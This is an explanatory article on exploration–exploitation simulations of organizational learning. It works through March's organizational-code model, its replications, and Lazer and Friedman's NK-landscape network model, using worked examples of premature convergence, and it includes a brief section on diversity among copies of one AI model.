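# Exploration–exploitation models of organizational learning and premature convergence

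## How groups that share what they learn can settle too early

Exploration–exploitation models of organizational learning are computer simulations of groups whose members look for good answers to a problem and learn from one another. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) introduced the best-known of these models, in which the members of an organization learn from a shared body of beliefs. In Lazer and Friedman's model (2007), people copy their neighbours on a communication network. In both models, fast learning and efficient communication improve a group's answers early on, but they also bring its members to the same answer, which leaves them nothing more to learn from one another. A group that learns more slowly can end up with a better answer.

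### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration means trying options whose value is still unknown, while exploitation means using or refining options that already work. March counted search, experimentation, play and discovery as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. A hospital explores when it tries an unfamiliar drug and exploits when it gets better at dosing a drug it already uses.

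An organization needs both to explore new practices and to exploit those it already knows, but the two compete for the same money, time and attention. An organization that only explores pays for experiments but gains few of the benefits, because it never becomes good at anything it finds, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a stable but second-rate practice. Managers decide part of the balance openly when they choose between investments. Budget rules, targets and incentive schemes determine the rest, often without anyone having decided it.

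The balance between exploration and exploitation tends to drift towards exploitation. March described the returns from exploration as less certain, slower to arrive and further removed from the person or department that does the work. His example compares basic research with product development. An engineer who refines an existing product soon learns whether the refinement worked, while a researcher who opens a new line of inquiry may wait years for a result, and the benefit may go to another department.

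Practice makes the drift stronger, because performance depends on users' skill as well as a method's potential, and people gain skill in whatever they already do. Suppose that a team's yearly result is the potential of its method multiplied by the team's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. The usual method has a potential of 60 and the team's skill at it stays at 0.9, which gives 54 a year. A new method has a potential of 100, but the team starts with a skill of 0.3 and gains 0.1 with each further year of use. The new method yields 30 in its first year, 40 in its second and 50 in its third. Its yearly result doesn't overtake the old method's until the fourth year, and its total result doesn't until the sixth. A team that compares the two methods after one year will go back to the old one, because all its evidence so far supports that choice. It also can't know in advance that the new method's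 potential is 100. Many new methods turn out worse than the old ones, so the caution is often correct.

For this reason, March wrote that adaptive processes are likely to become "effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long ...". He based this view on reasoning about feedback and on earlier theory. He did not measure how much real organizations explore, so his argument makes the drift plausible but doesn't establish how large it is.

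### Local optima

Patience alone does not always help, because the parts of some good answers improve performance only in combination. Lazer and Friedman give the example of three activities that each hurt performance alone but improve it together. With invented figures, a firm's performance might be 10 with none of the activities, 8 with any one, 7 with any two and 15 with all three.

Suppose a manager starts with none of the three activities and changes one thing at a time, keeping a change only if it improves performance. Adding any one activity lowers performance from 10 to 8, so she tries each, drops it, and stays at 10 for good. Trying harder or measuring more exactly would not help, since her measurements are correct. To reach 15, she would have to add all three activities at once, or accept two losses in a row with no sign that a gain would follow.

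Her position is a local optimum, meaning that no single small change would improve her solution, although a better one exists elsewhere. Modellers often picture the possible solutions as a landscape, in which height represents performance and a small change is a step to a neighbouring place. Someone who only steps upwards, a method usually called hill climbing, stops at the top of a nearby hill even if there is a higher one across the valley. Lazer and Friedman's model uses artificial landscapes of this kind.

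With three activities, the manager could test all eight combinations. With twenty activities to adopt or leave out, there are 1,048,576 combinations, too many to test, so people search near what they already have. Where they start therefore matters a lot. A manager who starts with two of the three activities, at a performance of 7, can reach 15 by adding the third. But dropping either activity also raises performance, to 8, and the only improvement after that leads back to 10. If she picks her first change at random, she has a one-in-three chance of reaching 15.

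### Diversity, and convergence that comes too early

A group can do better than a single hill climber because its members can start in different places. Suppose that Ada runs her branch of the firm with none of the activities, Ben with one and Cleo with two. Their results are 10, 8 and 7. If they compare results at once and everyone copies the best, all three branches move to 10. The average rises immediately from 8.3 to 10, but all three are then stuck, just as a single searcher would be, because no single change improves on 10.

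Suppose instead that they each make one change of their own before comparing. Ben and Cleo put up with worse results than Ada's for longer, but Cleo has a one in three chance of reaching 15. If she does, everyone copies her and ends at 15. If she doesn't, everyone copies Ada and ends at 10. The expected average after the comparison is therefore 11.7, against 10 for the group that compared straight away. That group gave up Cleo's combination when it was the worst of the three, even though it was the only one a single change away from the best answer.

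The hasty group lost diversity, meaning the differences among the beliefs or solutions that a group's members hold at one time. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, use the word similarly, for the variation among the solutions under consideration at a given moment. By this definition, near-identical people working on five different solutions are more diverse than people of different ages, professions and countries who all favour the same one.

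Convergence is the loss of that diversity as members come to agree. Groups often want this. Ben gains when he drops a poor method for Ada's better one, and when Cleo has found the combination worth 15, the sooner the others copy her the better. March described convergence between the beliefs of individuals and those of their organization as generally useful to both, but he saw a danger that members may adopt the organization's beliefs before the organization has had time to learn from theirs.

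Premature convergence occurs when a group settles on one answer while better answers remain unfound and its own search can no longer reach them. Early agreement does no lasting harm if the group can still reach the better answers. For example, if each of the three activities had improved results on its own, the branches could have agreed on Ada's starting point on the first day and still reached the best combination one activity at a time. Computer scientists also use the term for evolutionary algorithms, including genetic algorithms. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) explains that a population of candidate solutions can collapse into near-copies of one another before the algorithm has properly explored the alternatives.

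Slow communication also has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains that if a misleading idea spreads too quickly, a community of scientists may all adopt it and stop looking for a better one, but if news travels slowly and through few channels, a crucial finding by one scientist may take a long time to reach the rest. A group therefore does best when its members differ for long enough to test the good options and then come to agree, a pattern usually called transient diversity. Smaldino and colleagues reviewed six families of models and found in all of them that whatever prolongs diversity tends to improve the group's final answer but delays agreement. How long a delay is worthwhile depends on the task, and would differ between a team choosing an evacuation route and a team choosing a bridge design.

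### What an agent-based simulation can show

Premature convergence is hard to recognize outside a simulation, because a group that has agreed on a mediocre answer looks much like one that has agreed on the best possible answer. In both, the members are content and further small changes bring no improvement. In a simulation, the modeller has written the problem and knows how good the best answer is, so she can measure how far short of it the group stopped.

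The models of March and of Lazer and Friedman are agent-based simulations, programs that represent each member of a group separately. The modeller gives each simulated member, or agent, a starting belief or solution and writes rules for how agents search, whose results they can see and when they copy them. The program applies these rules to every agent, round after round, and records what happens to the group. Because the starting points and many of the steps are random, the modeller runs the program many times and averages the results. She then changes one rule, such as how readily agents copy, and repeats the runs. Everything else stays the same and the repeated runs average out chance, so she can attribute any change in the outcome to that rule, which no one could do with a real company.

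According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agent-based modeling goes back to models of social segregation and cooperation in the 1970s and 1980s. It suits questions about group patterns that arise from many small interactions and are hard to work out by hand from the rules. In these models, each agent copies something better than what it has. This is sensible for the agent at that moment, but when every agent does it, the search ends early, even though none of them intends that.

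A simulation of this kind shows only what follows from its rules, and people in real organizations may follow other rules. Smaldino and colleagues list the assumptions shared by the models they reviewed. The problem is specified well enough that anyone can compare two solutions directly, and it is too hard for one person to solve alone. The agents agree on which of two solutions is better, and each prefers the best one it knows. They also have the same goal and share information willingly. These conditions do not always hold. For example, one product design may be cheaper and another safer, with no agreed way to rank them, and departments that compete for a budget may keep their findings to themselves.

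The shared assumptions also limit what agreement among the models can prove. When six families of models produce the same result, it probably does not depend on the programming details of any one of them. It may still depend on the conditions that all six share, and Smaldino and colleagues warn against generalizing from the models uncritically. Šešelja (2022) notes that agent-based modeling has become well established in the philosophy of science, but that the question in her title, *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, remains largely open. On a cautious reading, a simulation shows how sharing findings quickly could harm a group, but experiments and observation are needed to establish whether it harms a particular group.

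### Copies of one AI model

The same concern arises when many copies of one AI model work on a problem. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and normally don't change while the model is in use. Any number of computers can run the same weights at once. Each copy is a running instance of the model, with the same weights as the others but its own context and random sampling.

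A copy's context is the text available to it: its instructions, the material it has read and the work it has done so far. Two copies with different contexts can behave quite differently, as one person might after reading two different files. Users control the instructions more directly than the rest of the context. A user can tell one copy to try algebra on a mathematical problem and another to look for a counterexample. A starting direction is a short instruction that sends one copy towards a different approach from the others.

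Random sampling can lead copies of a model to different solutions even when their contexts are identical. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the program that runs it usually draws one fragment according to those probabilities. One copy may draw a different word early on and then reason differently from the others. But the probabilities come from the weights and the context, so copies with the same context tend towards the same approaches. If the program always takes the most probable fragment, even the random differences nearly vanish. Copies can therefore hold different solutions, and so have diversity in the sense used above, but only through differences in their contexts or instructions, or through chance.

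When a group shares findings instantly, every copy can read every result as soon as it exists. A common folder comes close to this if each copy writes its results there and looks through it before every new step. A group that shares instantly is the extreme case of an efficient network, a communication network in which findings reach everyone in few steps, because each copy can get results directly from any other without delay. Instant access does not mean that a copy will read or act on every result. It may lack room in its context for all of them, or its instructions may tell it to continue with its own approach after it reads about a better result. In the example of the three branches, the harm came when everyone imitated Ada. Cleo could have read Ada's figures every morning without loss if she had continued her own experiment.

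Models of group learning raise two questions. Under what conditions does fast sharing leave a group with a worse final answer than slower sharing would? And do those conditions hold for many copies of one AI model, which start out more alike than the members of any human group and can exchange findings without delay?

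## March's model: members who learn slowly from a shared code

The organizational code in March's model represents the rules, procedures and norms that store what an organization knows. Members adopt beliefs from the code, and the code changes to reflect the beliefs of members who hold more true beliefs than it contains. March used the model to ask how fast each kind of learning should be for the organization to end with as many true beliefs as possible.

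### The rules of the model

Reality in the model is a list of m = 30 facts, called dimensions, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each could stand for a yes-or-no question that matters to a firm, such as whether its customers prefer long contracts. The organization has n = 50 members, and each holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every dimension. The program draws starting beliefs at random with equal probabilities, so a typical member begins with ten right beliefs, ten wrong ones and no opinion on the other ten dimensions. The code is also a list of 30 beliefs, all 0 at the start. March averaged 80 runs for each setting.

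Both kinds of learning happen in every period of a run. On each dimension where the code has a belief of 1 or −1 that differs from a member's, she adopts the code's belief with probability p1, the socialization rate. A neutral belief in the code has no effect on members.

The code learns from the superior group, which consists of the members who match reality on more dimensions than the code does. On each dimension, the program finds the majority belief in this group. If the code already has that belief, it stays as it is. If the code differs, it keeps its old belief with probability

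(1 − p2)^k

and otherwise adopts the majority's. Here p2 is the code learning rate, and k is the number of superior members who differ from the code on that dimension minus the number who don't. A larger majority makes a change more likely. This definition leaves it unclear how to count superior members with no opinion. Later versions of the model ignore them, so that k is the majority's lead among those who have an opinion.

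The members never observe reality, run tests or learn from mistakes, and the code has no direct access to reality either. The program uses reality only to work out which members outscore the code, and all improvement in the model comes from selecting these better-informed people. As Kavanagh (2011) points out in *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation*, this identifies the experts but not which of their beliefs are true. A firm would be in the same position if it knew which managers understood the market best but not which of their opinions were right, so it would copy their errors along with their insights.

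### One dimension by hand

Suppose customers do prefer long contracts, so reality has the value 1 on that dimension, but the code has −1. Seven members outscore the code overall. Five of them believe 1 and two believe −1, so k = 5 − 2 = 3. With p2 = 0.5, the code keeps its false belief with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and corrects it with probability 0.875. At p2 = 0.1 the probability of correction would be 0.271, and at p2 = 0.9 it would be 0.999. If the five were mistaken instead, the code would give up a true belief with the same probability, 0.875 at p2 = 0.5.

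While the code holds a false belief, members also learn that belief from it. A member who disagrees adopts the code's belief with probability p1 in each period, so her disagreement lasts 1/p1 periods on average, which is 10 periods at p1 = 0.1 and 1.1 periods at p1 = 0.9. The code can learn from her only during that time.

The difference matters if the code doesn't adopt the true belief at its first chance. At p1 = 0.1, four or five of the five dissenters will probably still disagree in the next period, so the code is nearly as likely to adopt the belief then. At p1 = 0.9, there will probably be one dissenter left or none. Most members will then hold the false belief, and nothing will prompt the code to change. Once the last member drops the true belief, the organization has converged prematurely on that dimension. It can't recover the belief, because the rules don't let anyone introduce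 a belief that neither the code nor another member holds.

### How the code overtakes its best-informed member

In the first period the code has no correct beliefs, so nearly every member scores higher than it does. The code therefore adopts the majority beliefs of nearly the whole membership, which are no better than guesses. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from March's published description and ran each setting 10,000 times. With p2 = 0.5, their code was right on 40% of the dimensions after its first round of learning, wrong on 40%, and still neutral on the rest.

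After that, the code begins to learn selectively. When it has 12 of the 30 dimensions right, it can learn only from members with at least 13 right. By chance, about eight of the fifty members start out that well informed. On average, these eight are right on 14 dimensions, wrong on 8 and neutral on 8, so their opinions are right 64% of the time. Their majority view is a useful guide, even though nobody can tell which dimensions it gets wrong. One round later, the code in Chanda and colleagues' simulation had 60% of the dimensions right and 32% wrong.

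The code then has 18 dimensions right, while the best-informed of fifty random members typically starts with about 16. From here on, a member can outscore the code only if she has adopted most of its beliefs and kept a few of her own that are right where the code is wrong. The group can thus come to know more than any member knew at the start. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, considers it one of the model's most important insights that people can learn as part of a suitably organized group when none of them could learn alone, and says that readers seldom notice it.

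The same reasoning shows that members can also learn too slowly. If p1 were 0, no member would adopt the code's beliefs, so almost no one would outscore the code after the second round, and the code would stop improving at about 60%. The lowest rate March tried was 0.1.

### Slow members and a fast code

Both kinds of learning reduce the differences between the members and the code. Every run ends in equilibrium, with all fifty members and the code sharing the same thirty beliefs, some of them false. Nobody then outscores the code, so nothing changes. Faster learning brings this equilibrium sooner.

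March found that the organization had by far the most knowledge at equilibrium when its members learned slowly and the code learned fast. A faster-learning code increased equilibrium knowledge when members learned slowly but reduced it when they learned fast.

The model's rules suggest a reason for the second half of this result. In the first period, the code learns from members who have not been selected for accuracy. Where the majority leads by five, a code with p2 = 0.9 almost certainly adopts the majority's belief, which is no better than a guess, and members with p1 = 0.9 then copy it within a period or two. A code with p2 = 0.1 adopts the belief with a probability of only 0.41, so it stays neutral on many dimensions for a while and leaves the members' own beliefs about them unchanged. By the time it adopts a belief on these dimensions, it may be learning from a smaller and better-informed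 group.

Fast learners help at first. Chanda and colleagues compared groups in which about seven-eighths of the members learned slowly (p1 = 0.1) and the rest fast (p1 = 0.9) with groups in which those proportions were reversed. In the sixth period, the mostly fast groups were slightly ahead, with 68.5% of the code's dimensions right against 66.3%. At equilibrium, the mostly slow groups had more than 80% right and the mostly fast groups about 70%, a gap of roughly three of the thirty dimensions.

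March saw a danger that members who learn fast will adapt to the code before it has learned from them. Each member still gains by adapting quickly, because the code is consistently closer to reality than the average member.

### A mix of fast and slow learners

March then divided the members into fast learners with p1 = 0.9 and slow learners with p1 = 0.1, and varied the proportions. He compared each mixed group with a group whose members all learned at the mixed group's average rate. The mixed group always ended with more knowledge.

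The time for which members keep a deviant belief helps to explain why. In a uniform group with p1 = 0.5, a deviant belief lasts 2 periods on average. In a group that is half fast and half slow, the average rate is also 0.5, but half of the deviant beliefs last 10 periods and the other half 1.1, which makes an average of 5.6. Slow learners add more to this time than fast learners take away, whatever the average rate:

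| Average p1 | Share of slow learners in the mix | Deviant belief lasts, uniform group | Deviant belief lasts, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | seven-eighths | 5 periods | 8.9 periods |
| 0.5 | one-half | 2 periods | 5.6 periods |
| 0.8 | one-eighth | 1.25 periods | 2.2 periods |

Fast and slow learners had not benefited equally when March measured their knowledge after 20 periods, before the groups had reached equilibrium. The slow learners had supplied most of the gains in the code's knowledge, because they were the ones who still disagreed with it. Most of those gains had gone to the fast learners, who adopted each improvement soon after the code did. Having slow learners in the organization helped the fast learners, but the reverse was not true.

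So a member has no private reason to learn slowly. If one slow learner among the fifty switches her rate from 0.1 to 0.9, she picks up each of the code's beliefs about nine periods earlier, and most of them are better than her own. The organization loses a dissenter and, as a result, some knowledge, but that loss is spread over fifty people and she will hardly notice her share. All the other slow learners can reason the same way, and if they all switch, the organization ends up worse off, which economists call a free-rider problem.

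Slow learners don't benefit later from learning slowly either, since everyone has the same beliefs at equilibrium. In simulations by Chanda and colleagues, slow learners remained at least one percentage point behind fast learners until about period 55 in mostly slow groups and period 43 in mostly fast ones. March concluded that an organization may have difficulty reaching the best proportion of slow learners if its members choose their own learning rates. This problem doesn't arise in the simulation because the modeller sets the proportion.

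### New members

Turnover is another source of deviant beliefs. In March's extended model, each member leaves with probability p3 in each period, and a recruit with random beliefs takes their place. At p3 = 0.1, about five of the fifty members leave each period. Turnover lowers members' average knowledge because it gives them less time to learn from the code.

The effect of turnover on the code, which March measured after 20 periods, depends on the socialization rate. When members learned slowly, turnover only made the code worse, since the organization already had enough dissenters and lost people before they had learned much. When members learned fast (p1 = 0.9), a moderate amount of turnover improved the code.

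The recruits brought this improvement even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced, because what the veterans knew was already in the code. Suppose the code has 21 dimensions right. A recruit begins with about ten right and has practically no chance of outscoring it on arrival. Her beliefs differ from the code's on about twenty dimensions, and after one period at p1 = 0.9 only about two of these differences remain. If she is right and the code is wrong on those that remain, she now outscores the code, and it can learn from her. Most recruits lose their differences without benefiting the organization, but a few add knowledge that no veteran could.

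The benefit depends on whom the organization hires. Recruits in March's model have random beliefs, and he noted that recruits whose beliefs already resemble the code would contribute much less. March had hired for variety himself. According to Kavanagh, when he built up a new school of social sciences at the University of California, Irvine, in the 1960s, the main question about a candidate was whether their ideas were interesting, not whether they matched those of the people already there.

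### A reality that changes

March next let reality change. In each period, every dimension flips from 1 to −1 or back with probability p4 = 0.02, or about three changes every five periods across the thirty dimensions. With p1 and p2 both at 0.5 and no turnover, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level, then fell to 0 and fluctuated around it. With a turnover of p3 = 0.1, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level.

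The value 0 does not fit the definition in March's text, where knowledge is the proportion of reality that the code represents correctly. Each dimension has only two possible values, so a code whose beliefs have become worthless would still be right about half the time, and its knowledge should fall to 0.5. Rodan, who had March's original program, scores a right belief as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a neutral one as 0, and takes the average. On this scale, chance would produce 0. March probably used the same scale in his graph, since he describes knowledge as declining towards chance. That would also explain why he credits the starting members with no knowledge on average, although a third of their beliefs are right.

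If March's other graphs use this scale too, a score of 0.8 at equilibrium means that 90% of the beliefs are right. His results rank the same either way, but the levels may not be percentages of correct beliefs.

The decline occurs because once all members agree with the code, nobody outscores it, so its beliefs stay fixed while reality changes. In each period, 2% of the right beliefs become wrong and 2% of the wrong ones become right. The score on Rodan's scale therefore shrinks by 4% a period and halves about every 17 periods. A group whose beliefs became fixed when 90% were right would on average have 70% right after 17 periods and 60% after 34. In March's runs, the decline began even before complete agreement, once too few differences remained for learning to keep up with the changes.

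Turnover prevents the decline because each recruit arrives with random beliefs, some of which match the new reality. It also creates another conflict of interest, because in a changing world each member does best by staying long in an organization where others come and go. March expected members to seek secure posts for themselves while trying to restrict them for others.

### When only first place counts

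In the model of the code and its members, a loss of diversity lowers the organization's final knowledge. In March's second model, a loss of diversity can harm the organization even when its average performance improves. This model replaces the code and its members with a competition between an organization and N rivals, in which only the best performer wins. Each rival's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The organization's performance is drawn from a normal distribution with mean x′ and variance v′.

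If the organization were exactly like its rivals, its chance of winning would be 1/(N + 1). March wrote P* for the actual probability that it beats all N of them, so it has a competitive advantage when

P* > 1/(N + 1).

An organization with mean x′ = −0.5 and variance v′ = 2 performs worse on average than its rivals but less predictably. It beats a single rival about 39% of the time, compared with 50% for an organization identical to its rivals. Against one rival, higher variance can never give an organization with a lower mean better than even odds. Against 100 rivals, it finishes first about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for an identical organization. The best of 100 rivals usually performs so well that only an exceptional result beats it, and exceptional results are more common when variance is high. As the number of rivals N grows, variance matters more, and in the limit the mean becomes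 irrelevant.

Learning often makes performance better and more reliable. People standardize their work and make fewer mistakes, but if they also produce fewer outstanding results, the organization may do better on average and still come first among its competitors less often. March applied this to the choice between several independent projects and one coordinated effort. Independent projects will probably have a lower average result, but they may still be the better choice for coming first because their results vary more. He also expected close collaboration and the exchange of information to make organizations better on average and more reliable, but less likely to come first.

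March did not simulate that last step. The mean and the variance are inputs to the second model, and whether communication reduces the chance of an outstanding result depends on the kind of work. The advantage of variance also disappears when the aim is to avoid coming last. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid being the worst in its region should prefer reliable methods.

### What later versions confirm and what they change

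Researchers have since found March's model harder to rebuild than its short list of rules suggests. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models: Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study*, report disparities between March's published description and the program that produced his results. Chanda and colleagues had already found the same when they obtained the program after building their own version. The program contained steps that the article doesn't mention, and they left these out because they considered them inconsistent with its theory. Their numbers therefore differ slightly from March's, but they found the same pattern, in which slow members with a fast code did best and mixed groups did better than uniform ones. They also confirmed that without turnover, a long period of change in reality leaves every combination of slow and fast learners with results not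 much better than chance.

The advantage of slow learning depends, however, on members' starting beliefs. Chanda and colleagues overwrote 15% of each member's starting beliefs with false ones, so a typical member began with 8.5 beliefs right and 13 wrong, instead of 10 of each. Groups of mostly fast learners then did better, ending with about 35% of the dimensions right, compared with about 17% for groups of mostly slow learners. The reversal began when they overwrote about 10% of the beliefs.

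The change was small for each member but large for the group, because all the added errors favoured the false answer. Random errors would have partly cancelled out in a group of fifty, but these made the majority wrong on most dimensions. After one round of learning, the code had 7% of the dimensions right and 84% wrong. A member then needed only three right beliefs to count as superior, so the code kept learning from badly informed members. Chanda and colleagues attribute the advantage of fast learning to the shorter time members spend under the influence of such a code. Groups made up mostly of slow learners take longer to converge, and their members lose more of the true beliefs they started with. Even the fast-learning groups did worse than they would have by tossing a coin for every answer. Slow learning gives an organization more time to draw on its members' beliefs, which helps only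 if the better-informed members tend to move the majority towards the truth.

The model's results depend just as much on how those members are selected. When Chanda and colleagues let the code learn from everyone instead of from the superior group, the members' learning rate no longer affected the outcome. Rodan tested a less drastic change, in which long-serving members sometimes replaced well-informed ones in the group that teaches the code. In a stable world, giving length of service a little weight made little difference, since longer-serving members also knew more, but when it was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing. In a changing world, knowledge fell steadily as length of service counted for more.

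Rodan also let members experiment, which March's rules do not allow. A member who experiments on a dimension replaces her belief with a random choice between 1 and −1. Experiments can bring back a true belief that everyone has given up, so agreement no longer has to be final. They can also replace true beliefs with false ones, and in a stable world a moderate amount of experimentation worked best. In a changing world, performance peaked at two levels of experimentation. Rodan found no theoretical explanation for this and thought it might be an artifact of the model.

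He compared free experimentation with two cautious policies. One let members experiment only on matters the code did not cover, and the other only on matters where they had no belief of their own. Neither did as well as the best level of free experimentation. In a changing world, only free experimentation kept knowledge at a useful level. The cautious policies rule out experiments on matters that people think they have settled, which include all of a converged group's mistakes.

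Slow socialization can be worse than fast socialization once new beliefs keep arriving. Rodan found this when members experimented freely, and his results on turnover were similar. In a stable world, slow socialization remained better, as in March's model, as long as fewer than 0.3% of members left per period, or about one departure every seven periods in an organization of fifty. Above 3%, organizations with faster socialization knew more. In a changing world, the thresholds were 0.1% and 10%. A steady supply of recruits maintains diversity without slow learners, and fast socialization then helps them learn what the organization already knows before they leave.

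Some turnover was still useful in Rodan's version. Compared with no turnover, the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. In a stable world the best rate was only about 1% per period, and at higher rates the organization lost more knowledge than the recruits brought in.

In all these versions, beliefs pass from one member to another only through the code. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, also let members learn directly from each other. They arranged the members in a space, with some close together and others far apart, and made part of their knowledge tacit. Tacit knowledge is what people can't write into a manual, such as how to judge by touch whether dough is ready, and in this version it passes only through direct contact. According to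 Chanda and colleagues, one finding was that learning from distant members becomes redundant if the code already carries knowledge between people who are far apart.

In March's original model, the code acts as an efficient network, because any belief it adopts is immediately available to all fifty members, however slowly they take it up. March could therefore slow learning only by making members less ready to change their minds. A version by Miller and Martignoni (2016), which Chanda and colleagues also describe, has no code, and members forget some of what they know. In that version, a higher rate of learning between members often increased the diversity of their beliefs, the opposite of what faster learning does in March's model. Other versions without a code divide the members into semi-isolated subgroups. Without a code, a belief can reach only those who are in contact with someone who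 holds it, so the speed at which it spreads depends on who is connected to whom.

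## Lazer and Friedman's model: copying the best neighbour on a network

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The network structure of exploration and exploitation*, modelled groups without an organizational code. Each of the 100 agents holds a complete solution to the same problem and sees only the solutions of the agents connected to it. The agents also know how well their own solutions perform, so, unlike the members in March's model, they can test changes. Lazer and Friedman varied the network while keeping the agents' behaviour the same, and measured how good the group's solutions became.

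### Building an NK landscape

The agents search an NK landscape, an artificial problem made up of N yes-or-no choices. How much each choice contributes to a solution's score also depends on K of the other choices. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed these landscapes to study how genes interact.

Suppose a bakery must decide whether to open early, whether to bake on site and whether to sell coffee (N = 3). How well each choice works depends on one other choice (K = 1). Opening early works best with fresh bread to sell, baking on site works best if customers stay for coffee, and coffee sells best to early commuters. The table gives invented contributions for each case, whereas a simulation draws these numbers at random between 0 and 1.

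| Choice | Depends on | No, other no | No, other yes | Yes, other no | Yes, other yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open early | Bake on site | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Bake on site | Sell coffee | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sell coffee | Open early | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A solution's score is the average of its contributions. A bakery that opens early and bakes on site but sells no coffee gets 0.9 for the first choice, 0.1 for the second and 0.2 for the third, so its score is 1.2/3 = 0.40. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, this solution is 110. There are eight solutions in all:

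| Solution | Contributions | Score | Single changes that improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 | 0.60 | none |
| 001 | 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.47 | to 000 or 011 |
| 010 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5 | 0.30 | to 000, 011 or 110 |
| 011 | 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.4 | 0.50 | to 111 |
| 100 | 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 | 0.37 | to 000, 101 or 110 |
| 101 | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 | 0.43 | to 001 or 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.40 | to 111 |
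| 111 | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 | 0.80 | none |

The best solution is 111, but 000 is a local optimum because changing any one digit lowers its score. A bakery that starts from a random solution, tries changing one random digit at a time, and keeps the changes that raise its score has an 11 in 16 chance of reaching 111. Otherwise it ends at 000.

The second peak exists only because the choices depend on each other. If K were 0, each choice would have one fixed contribution for yes and one for no, and the bakery could make the three choices separately.

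Lazer and Friedman used N = 20 and K = 5. Each choice's contribution depends on its own digit and five others, so it can take 2⁶ = 64 values. The program draws 64 random numbers for each of the 20 choices, or 1,280 in all, and these determine the scores of all 1,048,576 solutions.

A higher K makes the landscape more rugged. At K = 0, the landscape has a single peak. At K = 19, the highest possible value, changing one digit replaces all twenty contributions, so a solution's score gives no information about its neighbours' scores. Each solution then has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all twenty of its neighbours, so the landscape has about 50,000 local optima. At K = 5, the landscape still has many local optima, but neighbouring solutions tend to have similar scores, so searching near a good solution is worthwhile.

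With 20 digits, a computer can score every solution and so find the best one, the global optimum. Lazer and Friedman could therefore express scores as a share of the global optimum, with 1 as the maximum. Because some landscapes may be easier than others, they averaged their results over 1,000 landscapes. Scoring every solution is impractical in larger landscapes. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), a study of 100 simulated firms, the main landscape has 48 choices and therefore about 281 trillion solutions.

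Lazer and Friedman also skewed the scores by raising them to the eighth power. The average of twenty random numbers is seldom very high or low, so on an ordinary NK landscape most solutions have middling scores and even good ones don't stand out much. The eighth power spreads out the top of the range. A solution worth 90% of the global optimum then counts as 0.43, and one worth 75%, such as 000 in the bakery example, counts as only 0.10. The solutions keep their order, so an agent that copies whatever scores higher makes the same decisions as before, but a group's average now depends mainly on how many of its agents hold excellent solutions.

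### The rule that agents follow

Every agent starts with a random solution. In each round, it does the following:

1. It looks at the solutions of all the agents connected to it.
2. If the best of these scores higher than its own solution, it copies that solution.
3. Otherwise, it flips one random digit of its own solution and keeps the change if the score rises.

An agent that copies adopts all twenty digits of its neighbour's solution and does not experiment in that round. It gives up its old solution and the chance to improve it. An agent explores only when it sees no solution better than its own, so the more solutions it can see, the less often it explores.

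As an example of the rule, Dana, Emil, Fay and Gus run bakeries in a row, and all face the landscape in the table. Dana has solution 000 with a score of 0.60, Emil has 010 with 0.30, Fay has 110 with 0.40 and Gus has 011 with 0.50. All four act at the same time.

If everyone can see everyone else, Emil, Fay and Gus copy Dana in the first round. All four bakeries then score 0.60 and stay there because no single change improves on 000.

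Now suppose that each owner can see only the bakeries next door. Emil copies Dana, but Fay can't see Dana's bakery and copies Gus. Gus sees only Fay's lower score, so he experiments. He has a one in three chance of picking the right change, opening early, which would raise his score to 0.80. If he fails, he gets a second try in the next round, because Fay has copied his solution and he still sees nothing better to copy. By the third round Dana's solution has reached Fay, and Gus will copy it unless he has already found 111. If he has, the other three copy him one after another.

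The owners who see only their neighbours therefore have a 5 in 9 chance of ending with the best solution, while the fully connected owners have no chance. The expected average for owners who see only their neighbours is slightly lower after the first round, at 0.575 against 0.60, but it rises to 0.63 after the second.

### A line against a full network

Lazer and Friedman compared the same two arrangements with 100 agents. In the linear network, each agent is connected to the agents on either side, so the two at the ends have one connection each. In the totally connected network, every agent is connected to all 99 others.

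A common measure of a network's efficiency is its average path length. The distance between two agents is the smallest number of connections that link them, and Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), in *Local Optima Networks*, give the average over all pairs as

L = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ lᵢⱼ

where n is the number of agents, lᵢⱼ is the distance between agents i and j, and the sum runs over every pair once. A full network has an average path length of 1. For a line of 100 agents it is 33.7. Since agents copy only from those they are connected to, a solution travels at most one step per round, and it needs 99 rounds to get from one end of the line to the other.

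The full network did better at first, but the line overtook it at about round 18 and had better solutions from then on. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, an earlier version of the paper, Lazer and Friedman (2005) compared the efficient network to the hare, which starts fast, and the poorly connected one to the tortoise, which wins in the end.

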